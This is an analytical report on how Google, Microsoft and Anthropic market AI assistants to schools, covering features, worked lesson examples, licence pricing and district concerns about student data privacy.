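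For schools that don't use Google Classroom, Google promised a link to Moodle, another learning management system. It already had links to two others, Canvas and Schoology. All three links use LTI (Learning Tools Interoperability), a standard that lets a student open one company's tool inside another's system. The Moodle link was working by June but is the most basic of the three. Teachers using Moodle have to upload class materials by hand, whereas in Schoology they can select materials already there.

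### How Guided Learning answers a homework question

Guided Learning, which Google introduced in August 2025, is a study mode that makes Gemini ask questions and give hints before it gives an answer. Students turn it on with a button below the text box. *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025) compares the mode with ordinary Gemini on a physics homework problem. Ordinary Gemini gave all the information at once, while Guided Learning began by breaking the problem into steps.

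Control Alt Achieve (2025) demonstrated the mode with a maths problem in which Grace invests $5,200 at 4.6% interest, compounded daily. If a student asked how much she would have after three years, ordinary Gemini would probably show the formula, fill in the numbers and give the answer, about $5,969.

In Guided Learning the conversation might go like this (the details are invented). Gemini asks the student to pick out the important information, and the student lists the deposit, the rate and the three years. Gemini then asks which formula they should use, a question that the website *Gemini's Guided Learning Mode* gives as typical. The student remembers this one:

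**A = P(1 + r/n)^(nt)**

A is the final amount, P the deposit, r the yearly interest rate, t the number of years, and n the number of times a year the bank adds interest. The student uses 1 for n and gets $5,951. Gemini asks how often the bank adds interest if it compounds daily, but doesn't correct the answer. The student changes n to 365, works out 5,200 × (1 + 0.046/365)^1095 and gets about $5,969. Gemini might finish by asking why daily compounding earned Grace an extra $18.

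The student does all the arithmetic and finds the mistake, but this takes four or five messages instead of one. Reviewers disagree about whether this is pleasant. Tech & Learning's *Gemini's Guided Learning Mode From Google AI* found no other AI learning mode that worked as well, though it still couldn't replace a human tutor. Android Authority's reviewer answered "I don't know" three times in one session and kept getting more questions. When the reviewer asked for fewer, Gemini agreed but ended its reply with another question.

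Both reviewers were adults trying out a product. A 14-year-old with homework to finish has more reason to lose patience, and can turn the mode off and get the answer from ordinary Gemini. Google, which has run trials of its tutor, says Guided Learning is proven to improve learning, but even if that is true, the mode can only help students who keep it on.

### What Google added in June 2026

Google's June announcements partly address this problem by giving teachers more control. Google's *Launch Guide* (2026) for ISTE, a US education technology conference, describes a version of Guided Learning that a teacher assigns in Classroom. The teacher chooses the materials it uses and can see students' progress. Teachers can also lock screens to Guided Learning during a lesson so that students can't switch to ordinary Gemini. According to Mennuti's *Building AI tailored for education, with educators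 in the lead* (2026), the screen-locking tools require a paid licence, and the teacher and every student must have a Chromebook. Students who do their homework on another laptop can still switch to ordinary Gemini for a quicker answer.

Another new product, study notebooks, starts with a quiz to find out what a student doesn't know. Gemini then plans a series of short lessons and tracks the student's progress. Google offered study notebooks on personal accounts first and promised them for school accounts soon after. It also announced practice tests for the ACT (another US college entrance exam), the GRE (for graduate school) and Brazil's ENEM.

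Google launched a connection that lets Gemini use the assignments, grades and materials in a teacher's Classroom account. A teacher can ask which students seem to be falling behind in fractions and get exercises for them. At launch, the connection worked only in English and for users aged 18 and over.

Google also said it would let other companies' products use information in Classroom through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created. As with files in Google Drive, this could increase schools' reliance on Classroom while making it easier for them to use a rival assistant.

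### What is free and what costs money

The free edition includes most of what a student can use. In mid-2026 its users could send up to 25 prompts every four hours to Gemini's Pro model and up to 300 a day to its Thinking model. They could also make 20 images a day and get five long research reports a month. Paid editions give staff more AI, mainly inside the office apps. Google's list prices, before discounts, are as follows.

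| Edition or add-on | List price | AI features |
|---|---|---|
| Education Fundamentals | Free | Gemini, NotebookLM and basic Gemini tools in Classroom, for all ages |
| Education Plus | $6 per user per year | Higher NotebookLM limits and more AI tools for teachers in Classroom; some Gemini features in Docs, Slides, Sheets, Forms and Vids for users aged 18 and over |
| Teaching and Learning add-on | $60 per user per year | Much the same AI features as Education Plus, but a school can buy it for selected staff |
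| Google AI Pro for Education | $20 per user per month, with a one-year commitment | Full access to Gemini in the office apps, 20 research reports a day and 100 images a day, for users aged 18 and over |

Until January 2026, a school needed the AI Pro add-on, at $240 a year, to get Gemini in Docs or Slides. Google then moved some of these features into Education Plus, at $6, according to its *Launch Guide* (2026) for Bett. Given such a steep price cut, Google probably cares more about getting teachers to use Gemini than about what they pay for it.

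However, a school that buys Education Plus has to buy a licence for every enrolled student and active member of staff, even though students under 18 can't use Gemini in Docs. Those students do get other benefits, such as more storage and higher limits in NotebookLM.

Google has also raised the price of Education Plus from $5 to $6 per licence a year and stopped giving schools a free staff licence for every four student licences they buy. A hypothetical district with 10,000 students and 1,000 staff used to pay $50,000 a year. It now needs 11,000 licences, which cost $66,000, or 32% more, though a 10% discount may reduce the first-year cost. Google says the new prices reflect its investment in the paid editions. The increase is small per student, but it also fits the pattern of starting with low prices and raising them later.

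Buying AI Pro for the same district's 1,000 staff would cost $240,000 a year before discounts, over three times as much as Education Plus for everyone. Most districts will presumably buy it for a few people or not at all.

### Unwilling teachers and Microsoft districts

Teachers can have access to Gemini without wanting it. Google's Quickstart Guide encourages administrators to hold launch events and hang posters in student areas and staff lounges, which suggests that people don't adopt the assistant as soon as it becomes available. Google's *Empower educators with tools to transform education* (2026), a sales sheet, gives the total number of Workspace for Education users but not how many of them use Gemini.

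Some people would rather not have the new features. University of Puget Sound's *Google Workspace*, a help page for staff and students, notes that Google's AI features now appear whether or not an institution has asked for them, and explains how to turn many of them off. Schoolteachers may well not want them either, especially if they first learn of Gemini from a new tab in Classroom.

A district that buys software and trains its staff has a reason to make sure they use it, but one that got Gemini because nobody opted out by 1 August has spent nothing and may have no plan for it. Google's training could help if teachers find time for it. Gemini is also as easy to turn off as to turn on, so a district can remove it from every student's account within a day if parents complain or the school board votes against it.

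Google loses most of its head start in districts that use Microsoft. The district would have to set up Google accounts, accept Google's terms and label its users by age before anyone could open Gemini for Education. Its teachers would have two sets of files and two logins. The LTI links help only if the district uses Canvas, Schoology or Moodle, and Google's screen-locking tools are no use on Windows laptops. Khan Academy may be a better way for Google to reach these districts, because students can use Khan Academy's Gemini-powered Writing Coach whichever company supplies their school's email.

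## Microsoft: Copilot inside Microsoft 365

Schools that use Microsoft 365 already have Copilot Chat, a free chatbot that comes with the A1, A3 and A5 licences that give them Word, Teams and email. Microsoft also sells schools a more capable version, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Students must be at least 13 to use either, whereas Gemini for schools has no minimum age.

### Free Copilot Chat and the paid version

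Copilot Chat can search the web, read uploaded files and make images. In autumn 2025 Microsoft also added it to Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and OneNote, according to Tholfsen's *AI-powered teaching and learning for all Microsoft 365 education customers* (2025), a post by a Microsoft product manager.

The paid version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, can also search the user's emails, calendar, meetings, chats and files. To find out what the science department decided about next year's textbooks, a teacher using Copilot Chat has to find the minutes and upload them, while Microsoft 365 Copilot can look for them in the teacher's emails and Teams chats. The paid version also includes two agents, Researcher and Analyst (Microsoft, 2025).

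Until December 2025, schools paid the business price of $30 a month and only adults could use the paid version, as Hardin-Borbely (2025) explained in *Microsoft Announces New Academic Offering for Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The table lists the licences and prices as of late 2026. The A3 and A5 prices are for staff and come from *Microsoft 365 Education*, an unofficial guide by A Guide to Cloud.

| Licence | Price per user per month | What it includes |
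|---|---|---|
| A1 | Free, but Microsoft will retire it in January 2028 | Office apps in a browser, Teams, email, Copilot Chat |
| A3 | $3.25 for staff | The same, plus installed Office apps, device management and Minecraft Education |
| A5 | $8 for staff | The same as A3, plus more security, phone and data tools |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | $18 on top of another licence, for staff and for students aged 13 and over | Copilot that can search the user's own files, emails and meetings |

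For the hypothetical district with 1,000 staff and 10,000 students, buying Microsoft 365 Copilot for all staff would cost $216,000 a year, compared with $240,000 for Google's AI Pro add-on. Unlike Google, Microsoft also sells its licence for teenagers, but 10,000 student licences would cost another $2.16 million a year. Most students will probably only use the free version at school.

In December 2026 Microsoft began selling Copilot licences that don't require a Microsoft 365 subscription, according to Topedia Blog's *Licensing updates for Microsoft Cloud products* (2026). If schools can buy them, a district that uses Google's office software could add Copilot without switching. But it would get less for its money, because Copilot's main advantage is searching files and emails stored with Microsoft.

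Some newer features cost extra on top of the $18. Copilot Cowork is an agent that carries out longer tasks across a person's email, calendar and files. In autumn 2026 Microsoft added education tasks to it, such as preparing notes for a substitute teacher. Only staff with a paid Copilot licence can use these tasks, and the school also pays for each use.

### Planning a science lesson with Teach

Teach is a part of the Copilot app where teachers create class materials by filling in forms instead of writing long prompts. It is free for staff on any school licence that includes Copilot Chat.

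In this invented example, which follows the steps Microsoft describes, a grade 8 science teacher wants a 50-minute lesson on how heat moves. The teacher selects the subject, grade, language and length in Teach, and adds that the class has metal spoons, wooden spoons and hot water. Teach also has standards, the official lists of what students should know in each grade, from more than 35 countries. The teacher picks the state's science standards, finds the one on energy transfer and attaches last year's worksheet. Teach uses all of this to draft a lesson plan, which the teacher can edit or ask Teach to shorten.

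The teacher can then ask for a quiz of, say, eight questions. Teach drafts it in Microsoft Forms, where the teacher can fix any bad questions before students see it. For a written report on the experiment, Teach can make a rubric, a marking grid that describes weak, good and excellent work on each criterion. One row might cover whether the student explains why the metal spoon heats up faster.

A teacher can use Teach to simplify an article that some students may struggle with. For an article on heat conduction, the teacher could paste in the text, choose a grade 5 reading level and mark "conduction" and "insulator" as words to keep. Teach simplifies the rest and can add a glossary. It can also add examples to a text. For a paragraph on the same topic, *What's New in Microsoft EDU, Bett Edition January 2026* (Tholfsen, 2026) suggests a spoon in hot soup or an ice cube on a countertop.

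A unit plan covers several weeks of lessons. The teacher enters the length of the unit and the weekly timetable, and Teach puts the lessons in order, matches each to a standard and schedules the tests. Teachers had asked for this tool more than any other. Microsoft planned a preview for spring 2026 and announced unit plans again in June, but they were still in private preview in October, with general release due later that month.

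Teach can save a lot of typing, but students won't necessarily meet a standard just because the lesson is matched to it. The teacher still has to judge whether 50 minutes is enough for the experiment and whether the quiz tests what the class learned. The forms can also be tedious. One user complained under Tholfsen's 2025 post about having to re-enter the grade, subject and strand (the part of the subject) to find standards. Microsoft redesigned that menu a year later.

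### On for teachers, off for teenagers

In January 2026, Teach was on by default for school staff who had Copilot Chat. Microsoft confirmed this in a notice to administrators dated 6 January, which PUPUWEB's *MC1214185* (2026) reproduces. The notice covered staff with A1, A3 and A5 licences and required no action from administrators. A district that didn't want Teach had to remove Copilot Chat from its teachers as well. Google gives administrators more choice, since Gemini and its tools in Classroom have separate switches.

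Copilot Chat is off for students aged 13 to 17 until an administrator enables it. This is more cautious than Google's 2025 opt-out policy, but it makes Microsoft more dependent on administrators, who may never get around to changing the setting. Microsoft has been running webinars on how to change it.

### Study and Learn, Copilot's study mode

The Study and Learn agent is a study mode in Copilot for students aged 13 and over. It asks questions, gives hints, and makes flashcards and quizzes, at no extra charge to schools. Microsoft planned a preview for November 2025, moved it to late January 2026, and made the agent generally available to K-12 and university students in May, according to TheWinCentral.

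In October and November 2026 Microsoft made it much easier for schools to steer students towards this mode. Teachers can now attach Study and Learn to an assignment. Microsoft gives the example of a biology student who has to explain how energy moves through an ecosystem. The student understands food chains but not what happens when one population changes. When the student opens Study and Learn from the assignment, the agent already has the instructions and the teacher's files. To use an invented example, it might ask what would happen to foxes if the rabbits died out, and then what would happen to the grass. The student can take a practice quiz before writing the explanation.

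A teacher can also assign ordinary Copilot with a starter prompt, or choose "no AI use", which removes the AI button from the assignment. Microsoft acknowledges that this doesn't stop students from using AI elsewhere.

Copilot Chat now opens in the Study and Learn agent by default for K-12 students who have access to it. A student can close the agent with one tap and get ordinary Copilot, a weakness Google's Guided Learning shares. To address this, Microsoft added a lock that lets administrators restrict students to Study and Learn. Microsoft says K-12 schools worldwide requested the lock more than anything else, and it had finished rolling it out by the time it advertised its December webinars.

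Microsoft's lock restricts Copilot itself, so, unlike Google's screen-locking tools, it should also work when students do homework on another computer. Students can still open ChatGPT on their phones, and a strict lock may encourage some to do that.

In June 2026 Microsoft also included Copilot Notebooks with Microsoft 365 Education at no extra cost (Microsoft, 2026). Students use the tool to collect class files and turn them into study guides and quizzes. In October 2025 it had required a paid Copilot licence. Google's NotebookLM, which does much the same, was already free for schools, so Microsoft would have found it hard to keep charging.

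### Learning Zone, Minecraft and other learning systems

Learning Zone is a free Windows app for making interactive lessons. A teacher enters a goal and can attach materials, and the app creates slides and exercises that adapt to students' answers. At launch, teachers needed a Copilot+ PC to make lessons, a Windows computer that can run AI models without sending data to the cloud. Students could use ordinary computers. Tholfsen wrote that they could do the lessons on any device, which would include Chromebooks, but Microsoft's announcement mentioned only Windows 11 PCs.

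The hardware requirement gave schools a reason to buy new laptops, but many teachers couldn't try Learning Zone without one. In June 2026 Microsoft opened the app to all Windows 11 devices for a one-year trial. If the requirement returns in mid-2027, teachers who rely on the app may need a new laptop to keep making lessons with it. In October, Microsoft added a mode for classrooms with only one computer, in which the teacher projects questions and the class works through them together.

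Minecraft Education, a school version of the building game, comes with A3 and A5. Teach can write lesson plans for it, including instructions for teachers who have never played. The game also has lessons about AI. In one, a detective called Reed Smart investigates three cases of AI misuse, and students learn to analyse deepfakes and spot AI-generated content. These lessons apparently don't require a chatbot, so they could help Microsoft reach children too young for Copilot.

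Many schools keep their courses in a system that Microsoft doesn't make. Microsoft's tools work inside Canvas, Schoology, Blackboard, Brightspace and Moodle at no extra cost, through LTI, the same standard that Google uses. Microsoft doesn't list Google Classroom among the supported systems. In Canvas, a teacher can draft a lesson with Copilot inside a course and publish it there.

In November 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced Microsoft Classroom, a more direct rival to Google Classroom. It will combine assignments, grades, class notebooks, Teach, and Study and Learn in one app, with a preview in early 2027. Microsoft already offers most of these tools in Teams, but Teams also has chats, channels and meetings that a primary school class may not need. Schools that are happy with Google Classroom have little reason to move, so the new app will probably matter most to schools that already use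 Microsoft.

### A free year for university students

In January 2026, Microsoft made a separate offer to university students to attract people who will soon start work. Eligible students get 12 months of Microsoft 365 Premium and LinkedIn Premium Career for free. Microsoft 365 Premium includes Word, Excel and PowerPoint with Copilot, high limits on AI use, and the Researcher and Analyst agents. Premium Career is a subscription for job seekers on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. The offer is for a limited time and isn't open in every country. Students sign up with Microsoft directly, so their university doesn't have to be a customer.

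Microsoft didn't give a price for the second year when it announced the offer. In an earlier deal, US college students got three free months of Microsoft 365 Personal, a cheaper plan, and then paid half price, which Microsoft put at $4.99 a month. Microsoft could offer a similar discount on Premium, which might keep some students as customers.

Others will have good reasons to leave. A student who takes the offer in their final year will start work around the time it ends. By then they may not need help finding a job, and their employer may give them Word and Copilot Chat. The free year could still benefit Microsoft if those graduates want the paid version of Copilot at work, but their employers would have to buy it.

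### Microsoft already sells to future employers

Google needs former students to choose its products for themselves, or to keep using services that earn it money from advertising. Microsoft can also reach them through their employers, which buy its software. A student who used Gemini throughout school may still use Outlook and Excel every working day. Microsoft can therefore keep its business customers even if schools choose a competitor, much as it did when Apple led in schools.

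Microsoft also charges businesses more. Microsoft 365 Copilot for businesses has a list price of $30 a month, or $360 a year, about six times what a student would pay for the half-price Personal plan. But few business subscribers pay for it, and discounts had done little to change that by March 2026, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Schools could help sales if graduates arrive at work knowing how to use Copilot and ask for it. Employers would then get more out of each licence and might spend less on training.

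Most students, however, will have learned to use the free version. Employers that subscribe to Microsoft 365 can give them the same Copilot Chat at no extra cost, so a habit formed at school won't earn Microsoft anything more from an employer that is happy with it. Microsoft gains only if graduates want the paid features, or if Copilot is one reason their employer stays with Microsoft 365. Google's presence in schools could make this harder, because graduates who are used to Gemini can compare it with Copilot and may tell their employer they prefer it.

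In September 2026, Microsoft showed a single Copilot app that replaces separate apps for home and work, as Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'*. This makes the move from school to work a little easier, because a graduate can keep using a familiar app with a new account, even if their school files and chats stay behind.

### The end of the free A1 licence

In November 2026 Microsoft announced changes that will make its software more expensive for many schools. Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft Shakes Up Its M365 Education Portfolio* that Microsoft told customers and partners this was its biggest update to the education range in more than a decade. The prices of A3 and A5 will change little, but Microsoft is withdrawing the free A1 licence. According to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft is retiring its free school plan in 2028* (2026), Microsoft stopped selling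 A1 directly on 5 November, partners must stop on 1 May 2027, and Microsoft will retire the licence on 1 January 2028. Some schools can keep A1 for longer under existing agreements.

A new free licence, A0, is only for students who actively use Windows devices and whose school pays for all its teachers to have at least A2, another new licence. This is tying, in which a company supplies one product only to customers who also take another. A0 includes the Office apps and Minecraft Education, but not Teams, SharePoint or email. Cawley (2026) reported in *The next chapter is shaped by what education leaders are asking for* that schools face big bills if they want to keep student mailboxes.

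Suppose the hypothetical district uses A1 for everyone. If it moved its 1,000 staff to A3 at $3.25 each a month, it would pay $39,000 a year to replace free licences, though A2 will presumably cost less. Each paid teacher licence allows up to 20 free student licences, which would easily cover 10,000 students with Windows laptops. Students with Chromebooks wouldn't qualify.

Schools that already pay for staff licences may be affected too. Many get student licences through the Student Use Benefit, which Microsoft also plans to end from January 2028, according to Alex's *Microsoft education licensing changes* (2026). The details could still change. It is unclear whether students on A0 will have Copilot Chat, which today comes with A1, A3 and A5. They may also not get Microsoft's new Classroom app, which the company plans to include only in A2 and above.

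The changes fit the pattern of starting with low prices and then raising them. They also risk weakening Microsoft's position in schools, because Google's free edition has no end date and includes email, Classroom and Gemini. A district that has to pay or lose its students' mailboxes has a good reason to compare Microsoft's offering with Google's. Microsoft may be willing to lose some of these schools because they pay it nothing now and it expects many of their students to use its products later at work.

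## Anthropic: free Claude accounts for teachers

Unlike Google and Microsoft, Anthropic has no laptop, office suite or learning management system in schools, so it has to persuade teachers one by one to use another website, or connect Claude to other companies' products that schools already use. It tries to do both with Claude for Teachers, a free version for American school staff that it introduced on 14 July 2026. Students can't use it, because Anthropic's minimum age for Claude is 18.

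### Claude at universities

The age limit mattered little for Anthropic's first education product, Claude for Education, since nearly all university students are adults. It launched in April 2025 with a study feature called Learning mode, which Anthropic developed after holding focus groups with students. In an example from Campus Technology's *Anthropic Launches Claude for Education* (2025), Claude might ask "How would you approach this problem?" before offering any solution. It also points out the main ideas behind a problem and provides templates for research papers and study guides.

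VentureBeat reported that Anthropic later gave Learning mode to all Claude users, who select it from a menu of styles. Like Google's Guided Learning, it therefore helps only students who choose to use it.

Anthropic also partners with CodePath, a nonprofit that teaches computer science to college students, to bring Claude and the programming tool Claude Code into its courses. These students are close to starting work, and many employers already pay for Claude, so any habit they form of using it has little time to fade.

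### Who qualifies and what they get

According to Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude for Teachers*, any adult who works for a US K-12 school or district can get a free account, including aides, librarians and administrators. Anthropic's later help page, *Claude for Teachers*, lists teachers, coaches, librarians, counsellors and "other certificated staff", so it is unclear whether an aide without a certificate still qualifies. Teachers in other countries don't qualify, though some get Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Teach For All.

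Applicants need a school email address and a document that proves their job, such as a school ID, a contract or a pay stub. An outside firm, Goodstack, checks the document, usually within a day, and teachers have to prove their status again from time to time. Ditch That Textbook's *Claude for Teachers* (2026) describes an application that took a little over 20 minutes, including time spent finding a pay stub and blacking out the sensitive parts. A teacher in a Google district can start using Gemini without applying.

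In *Claude for Teachers Is Free for a Year, but I Have Questions*, Reimers describes being rejected by the check despite running professional development for TCEA, a Texas educators' association. The rejection fits the rules because Reimers doesn't work for a school, but people who train teachers can do a lot to spread a product.

Verified teachers get the features of Claude Pro, a paid plan for individuals, with usage limits that reset every five hours and every week. Benjamin Riley, a critic of AI in schools who runs the think tank Cognitive Resonance, gained access in July. According to Cognitive Resonance's *Why is Claude for Teachers?*, he lost access to Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, three days after signing up, and ran out of credit after 30 minutes of using Claude to play Zork, an old text adventure game. Playing Zork probably uses far more computing power than writing a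 lesson plan.

Anthropic first promised a year of free access to anyone who signed up by 30 June 2027. On 13 November 2026 it extended free access to 30 July 2028 for everyone, which helps early users most. A teacher who joined in July 2026 gets a second free year, while one who joins in June 2027 gets only about an extra month.

Anthropic hasn't announced a price for the period after that. Drew Bent, its education lead, hopes to keep the product free and said "Our education team doesn't have revenue goals" (Langreo, 2026, *Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers. Why Some Critics Are Concerned*). Even if the team has none, Anthropic as a whole does, and it could still introduce a price in 2028.

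### What "all 50 states" covers

Bent said teachers had found other AI tools "nice in theory" but not built around the standards they have to teach. Each US state adopts its own standards, and a chatbot can easily get them wrong. Ohio and California, for example, word their third-grade fractions standards differently, according to Learning Commons' *Academic standards alignment*.

Claude for Teachers uses a database called Knowledge Graph when it plans a lesson. Learning Commons, the education arm of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg's philanthropic organisation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, maintains the database. For each academic standard, it holds the exact text, the smaller skills involved, and links to what students learn before and after. Learning Commons' president, Sandra Liu Huang, gave the example of ratios in sixth grade, which build on work with the coordinate plane in fifth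 grade and lead to percentages in seventh.

Anthropic advertises a connection to curricula mapped to the standards of all 50 states. The database has every state's standards in maths, English, science and social studies, but the material built on them is much less complete, and history teachers get little beyond the standards themselves. According to Learning Commons' *Introduction*, the database breaks standards into smaller skills for maths from kindergarten to grade 12 in more than 40 states, but for English only up to grade 2 and in 12 states. The links between earlier and later standards cover only maths, as does the one curriculum it lists, from the publisher Illustrative Mathematics, though Anthropic also offers teachers science materials from OpenSciEd.

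Dylan Kane, a middle school maths teacher in Colorado who hadn't tried Claude for Teachers, told Langreo that knowing the standards matters much less than knowing how they build on the previous year's and how to break them into manageable pieces. The database can help Claude with both in maths, but not yet in most other subjects. Kane also thought that chatbots could already do this reasonably well when prompted skilfully. If so, the database will be most helpful to teachers who don't prompt skilfully.

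The other part of the product is a library of teaching skills, which are sets of written instructions that Claude loads when they match a teacher's request. Anthropic and Learning Commons wrote the first two, for planning lessons and for adapting them to students at different levels. In August 2026 they added one that helps teachers prepare to teach an existing lesson and one for short checks of what students have understood. The checks covered only maths at first.

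### From a request to a finished lesson

This example is invented but follows the steps that Learning Commons describes. A teacher types "I'm teaching long division to 5th graders" and says the lesson is 50 minutes long. Learning Commons' *K-12 Lesson Plan Creation* lists the quoted sentence among the requests that make Claude load the planning skill, even though it doesn't mention a lesson plan.

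Claude first looks up the standard. If the school's state uses the Common Core, a set of standards shared by many states, fifth graders are expected to divide by two-digit numbers using what they know about place value, and to explain their working. They don't have to master the usual written method of long division until sixth grade. Claude can use this to plan a lesson that starts with a reminder of how students divided by one-digit numbers in fourth grade, then has them reason about division.

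The plan then needs a main problem, say 2,448 ÷ 24. Students could take away 100 groups of 24, which leaves 48, and then two more groups, for an answer of 102. A common mistake is to leave out the zero and write 12. The plan should name this mistake, explain the thinking behind it and suggest a response. For example, the teacher could ask the student to multiply 24 by 12, which gives only 288. According to Learning Commons, the skill doesn't allow vague warnings that some students may struggle.

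Claude produces a lesson plan with timed stages, a student worksheet, and an observation sheet where the teacher can note, for instance, which students estimated the answer before dividing. The teacher checks all three, asks for changes, and gets the documents in Word format.

If students in a class are at very different levels, the teacher can ask Claude to adapt the lesson. Claude then writes three worksheets that keep the same standard. Students who are behind still divide 2,448 by 24, but their sheet might show a rectangle already split into 100 columns and 2 columns. Students who are ahead might have to make up another division problem with a zero in the middle of the answer.

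Before the lesson, the teacher can also practise with the preparation skill. According to Learning Commons, Claude shows one small piece of student work at a time, perhaps the answer of 12, and waits for the teacher to interpret it before giving its own view. This resembles a study mode for teachers, and could reduce the risk Kane raised that new teachers lose skills or never develop them because AI does their planning.

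None of this is unique to Anthropic. Microsoft's Teach also adapts lessons and matches them to standards, and Riley found the lesson planner no different from what OpenAI and Google offer. In response to doubts about the database, Huang cited internal research that found AI models more useful when they had access to it. Learning Commons also scores sample lessons against a list of pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether a plan quotes the standard word for word. Another AI model assigns the scores, which can show whether a lesson follows the instructions but not whether children learn more from it. Anthropic planned to test how Claude for Teachers affects teachers' wellbeing and practice in Detroit's public schools, starting in autumn 2026.

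Anthropic is willing to share its main advantage with competitors. According to Sarlin in *Claude for Teachers*, Bent said on a podcast that the company doesn't want the Learning Commons connection to set Claude apart and hopes every AI tool for schools will have it. The skills are free to download and work with other companies' models. This could improve all the assistants that schools use, but it may also soon let teachers who like Claude's lesson plans get similar ones from Gemini without leaving Google Classroom.

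### Cowork and connections to other software

Claude for Teachers includes Cowork, an agent that can carry out multi-step tasks and save the results as files. A teacher can ask it for a full set of lesson materials and come back later to finished slides and student handouts. It can also work with files already on the teacher's computer.

Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers in action* demonstrates two uses. In one, a high school teacher gives Cowork a folder of scores, attendance records and notes on how the class is grouped. Cowork returns a report on the class and a lesson with different work for each group. In the other, an elementary school teacher sets up a routine that runs at four o'clock every school day. Claude reviews a recording of that day's lesson made with TeachFX, a tool that analyses classroom talk. It then comments on the teaching and drafts the next day's plan while the teacher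 drives home.

Anthropic connected nine education products to Claude for Teachers, including TeachFX, MagicSchool and Canva. Teachers can also connect Google Drive and Microsoft 365. Bent described Claude as "kind of a mission control" for these tools. In the long division example, a teacher with a Brisk Teaching account could have Brisk make a short quiz and send it to students as a Google Form. Claude's work would reach the students through software the school already uses.

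These connections make up for some of what Anthropic lacks, but they depend on other companies, and teachers generally need an account with each one. Several of these companies also sell lesson planning to schools, so a free Claude competes with them. Bent said that many education tools run on Claude, so Anthropic presumably earns money when schools use them, which gives it a good reason to keep the customers that make them in business.

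### Why students under 18 can't use Claude

No K-12 student can get a Claude account through Claude for Teachers. Anthropic bars everyone under 18 from its apps and uses age-checking services to enforce the rule. An 18-year-old high school student can open an ordinary account. Younger students can use Claude only inside another company's product, such as the reading tutor Amira.

Bent said that Anthropic is concerned about AI's effect on students' long-term learning and that tools for students need great care. Anthropic also argues in its announcement that the evidence on AI tools for students is mixed, while tools for teachers can improve teaching and results.

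This policy limits what Anthropic can gain from Generation Alpha. A student who likes the ChatGPT answers a teacher shows in class can open an account at 13, but one who likes Claude's may have to wait years and will probably use something else in the meantime. Children can't form a habit of using Claude, save work in it or have it as their default, so Anthropic can win them over only through their teachers' influence.

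Even that effect may be weak. The earlier estimate that a teacher's use of Claude is worth about $140 to Anthropic assumed that 150 students see it. But Bent presents the product mainly as help with work teachers do in the evenings and at weekends, and students who get a printed worksheet can't tell that Claude wrote it. The effect will be larger if teachers use Claude on the classroom screen or recommend it, especially to older students. The oldest members of Generation Alpha turn 18 in 2028, the year the free offer is due to end.

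Riley finds it hard to see why Anthropic is giving teachers free accounts, since it makes its money from businesses and there is little to earn from schools. He suggests it may want data, but this is unlikely to be the main reason because Anthropic's terms rule out training its models on teachers' conversations. Goodwill and future sales to districts seem more plausible reasons. Teachers may also pay for Claude themselves if the free offer ends.

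### How ChatGPT for Teachers compares

OpenAI launched a product for teachers, on very similar terms, eight months before Anthropic did. The table compares the two products as of late 2026, based on the companies' own help pages.

| | Claude for Teachers | ChatGPT for Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | July 2026 | November 2025 |
| Current price | Free | Free |
| End of free period | 30 July 2028 | June 2028 |
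| Price afterwards | Not announced; Anthropic hopes to keep it free | Not announced; OpenAI aims to keep it affordable |
| Who qualifies | Verified staff of US K-12 schools and districts | Verified staff of accredited US K-12 schools and districts |
| Student accounts | None | None, but students aged 13 and over can use ChatGPT separately |
| Free controls for districts | Since August 2026 | Since launch |

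Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised a price for the 2028–29 school year, but OpenAI said at launch that it would try to keep its price "close to free", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches bespoke ChatGPT for teachers* (2025). The companies' free periods differ by a month, which is unlikely to sway many teachers.

A bigger difference is that a teacher with a ChatGPT workspace can invite colleagues from the same district and share projects with them, while Anthropic has turned off invitations in individual teachers' accounts. ChatGPT can also make images. Ditch That Textbook says Claude can't, but finds Claude's answers more insightful. OpenAI also has an agent for longer tasks, so Cowork isn't a clear advantage for Anthropic.

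Anthropic's announcement, last updated in November, doesn't give the number of teachers who have signed up. OpenAI hasn't published a count of users either, but it reports that educators sent ChatGPT more than 1.9 million messages about time-saving tasks between 1 January and 16 July 2026, including 900,000 about report cards and progress reports and 800,000 about lesson planning. If all of these came from the nearly 150,000 staff in OpenAI's first group of districts, they would have sent an average of about 13 each in six and a half months. This doesn't suggest that most of them plan every lesson with ChatGPT, though they may have used it for much else.

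### Accounts without the district's approval

Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers without a version for districts, and some of the people who run school technology were furious. Phillips, a district administrator, writes in *Anthropic Launched Claude for Teachers. We Blocked It for Our District* that Claude is one of the best AI models available but that the launch was one of the biggest mistakes of its kind in years. Phillips objected that Anthropic encouraged teachers to work with assessment data, attendance records and notes from special education meetings before their districts had any control over the accounts. If a teacher uploads such records to an unapproved product, Phillips's district treats it as a data breach and has to find out which students it affects.

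The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) limits how schools may share student records. Anthropic told teachers that it protected student information in line with this law. But Amelia Vance, a student privacy expert, told Langreo that a supplier can't declare itself compliant, because the law applies to school districts. The district has to decide which legal exception lets it share the records, or whether it needs parents' consent, and teachers can very rarely make that decision. The law firm Shipman & Goodwin told Connecticut districts that they also have to consider how long to keep the records teachers create with Claude and who can request them.

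Mark Racine, a former technology leader for Boston's schools, welcomed the competition Anthropic brings but criticised the company for skipping district leaders. Districts have been trying to teach staff to be cautious about uploading data, and Anthropic, a well-known company, was inviting them to upload it. Leonie Haimson of the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy also objected that individual sign-ups bypass school IT departments, according to Straight Arrow News' *Big tech pitches AI for teacher burnout. Educators call it a Band-Aid*.

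Anthropic changed course fairly quickly, adding a note on 21 July that district and state policies determine how teachers may use student data. On 28 August it rewrote its examples so that teachers upload only data that doesn't identify students, and said that uploading anything else requires authorisation from the school or district. Education Week (2026) cited these changes as a sign that AI companies themselves can be unsure what data their tools will collect.

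The correction makes the product safer but less convenient. A teacher without authorisation has to remove names from every set of scores before Cowork can analyse them, which takes up some of the time Cowork saves. The lesson recording in the four o'clock routine is even harder to anonymise because it is likely to include students' names and voices.

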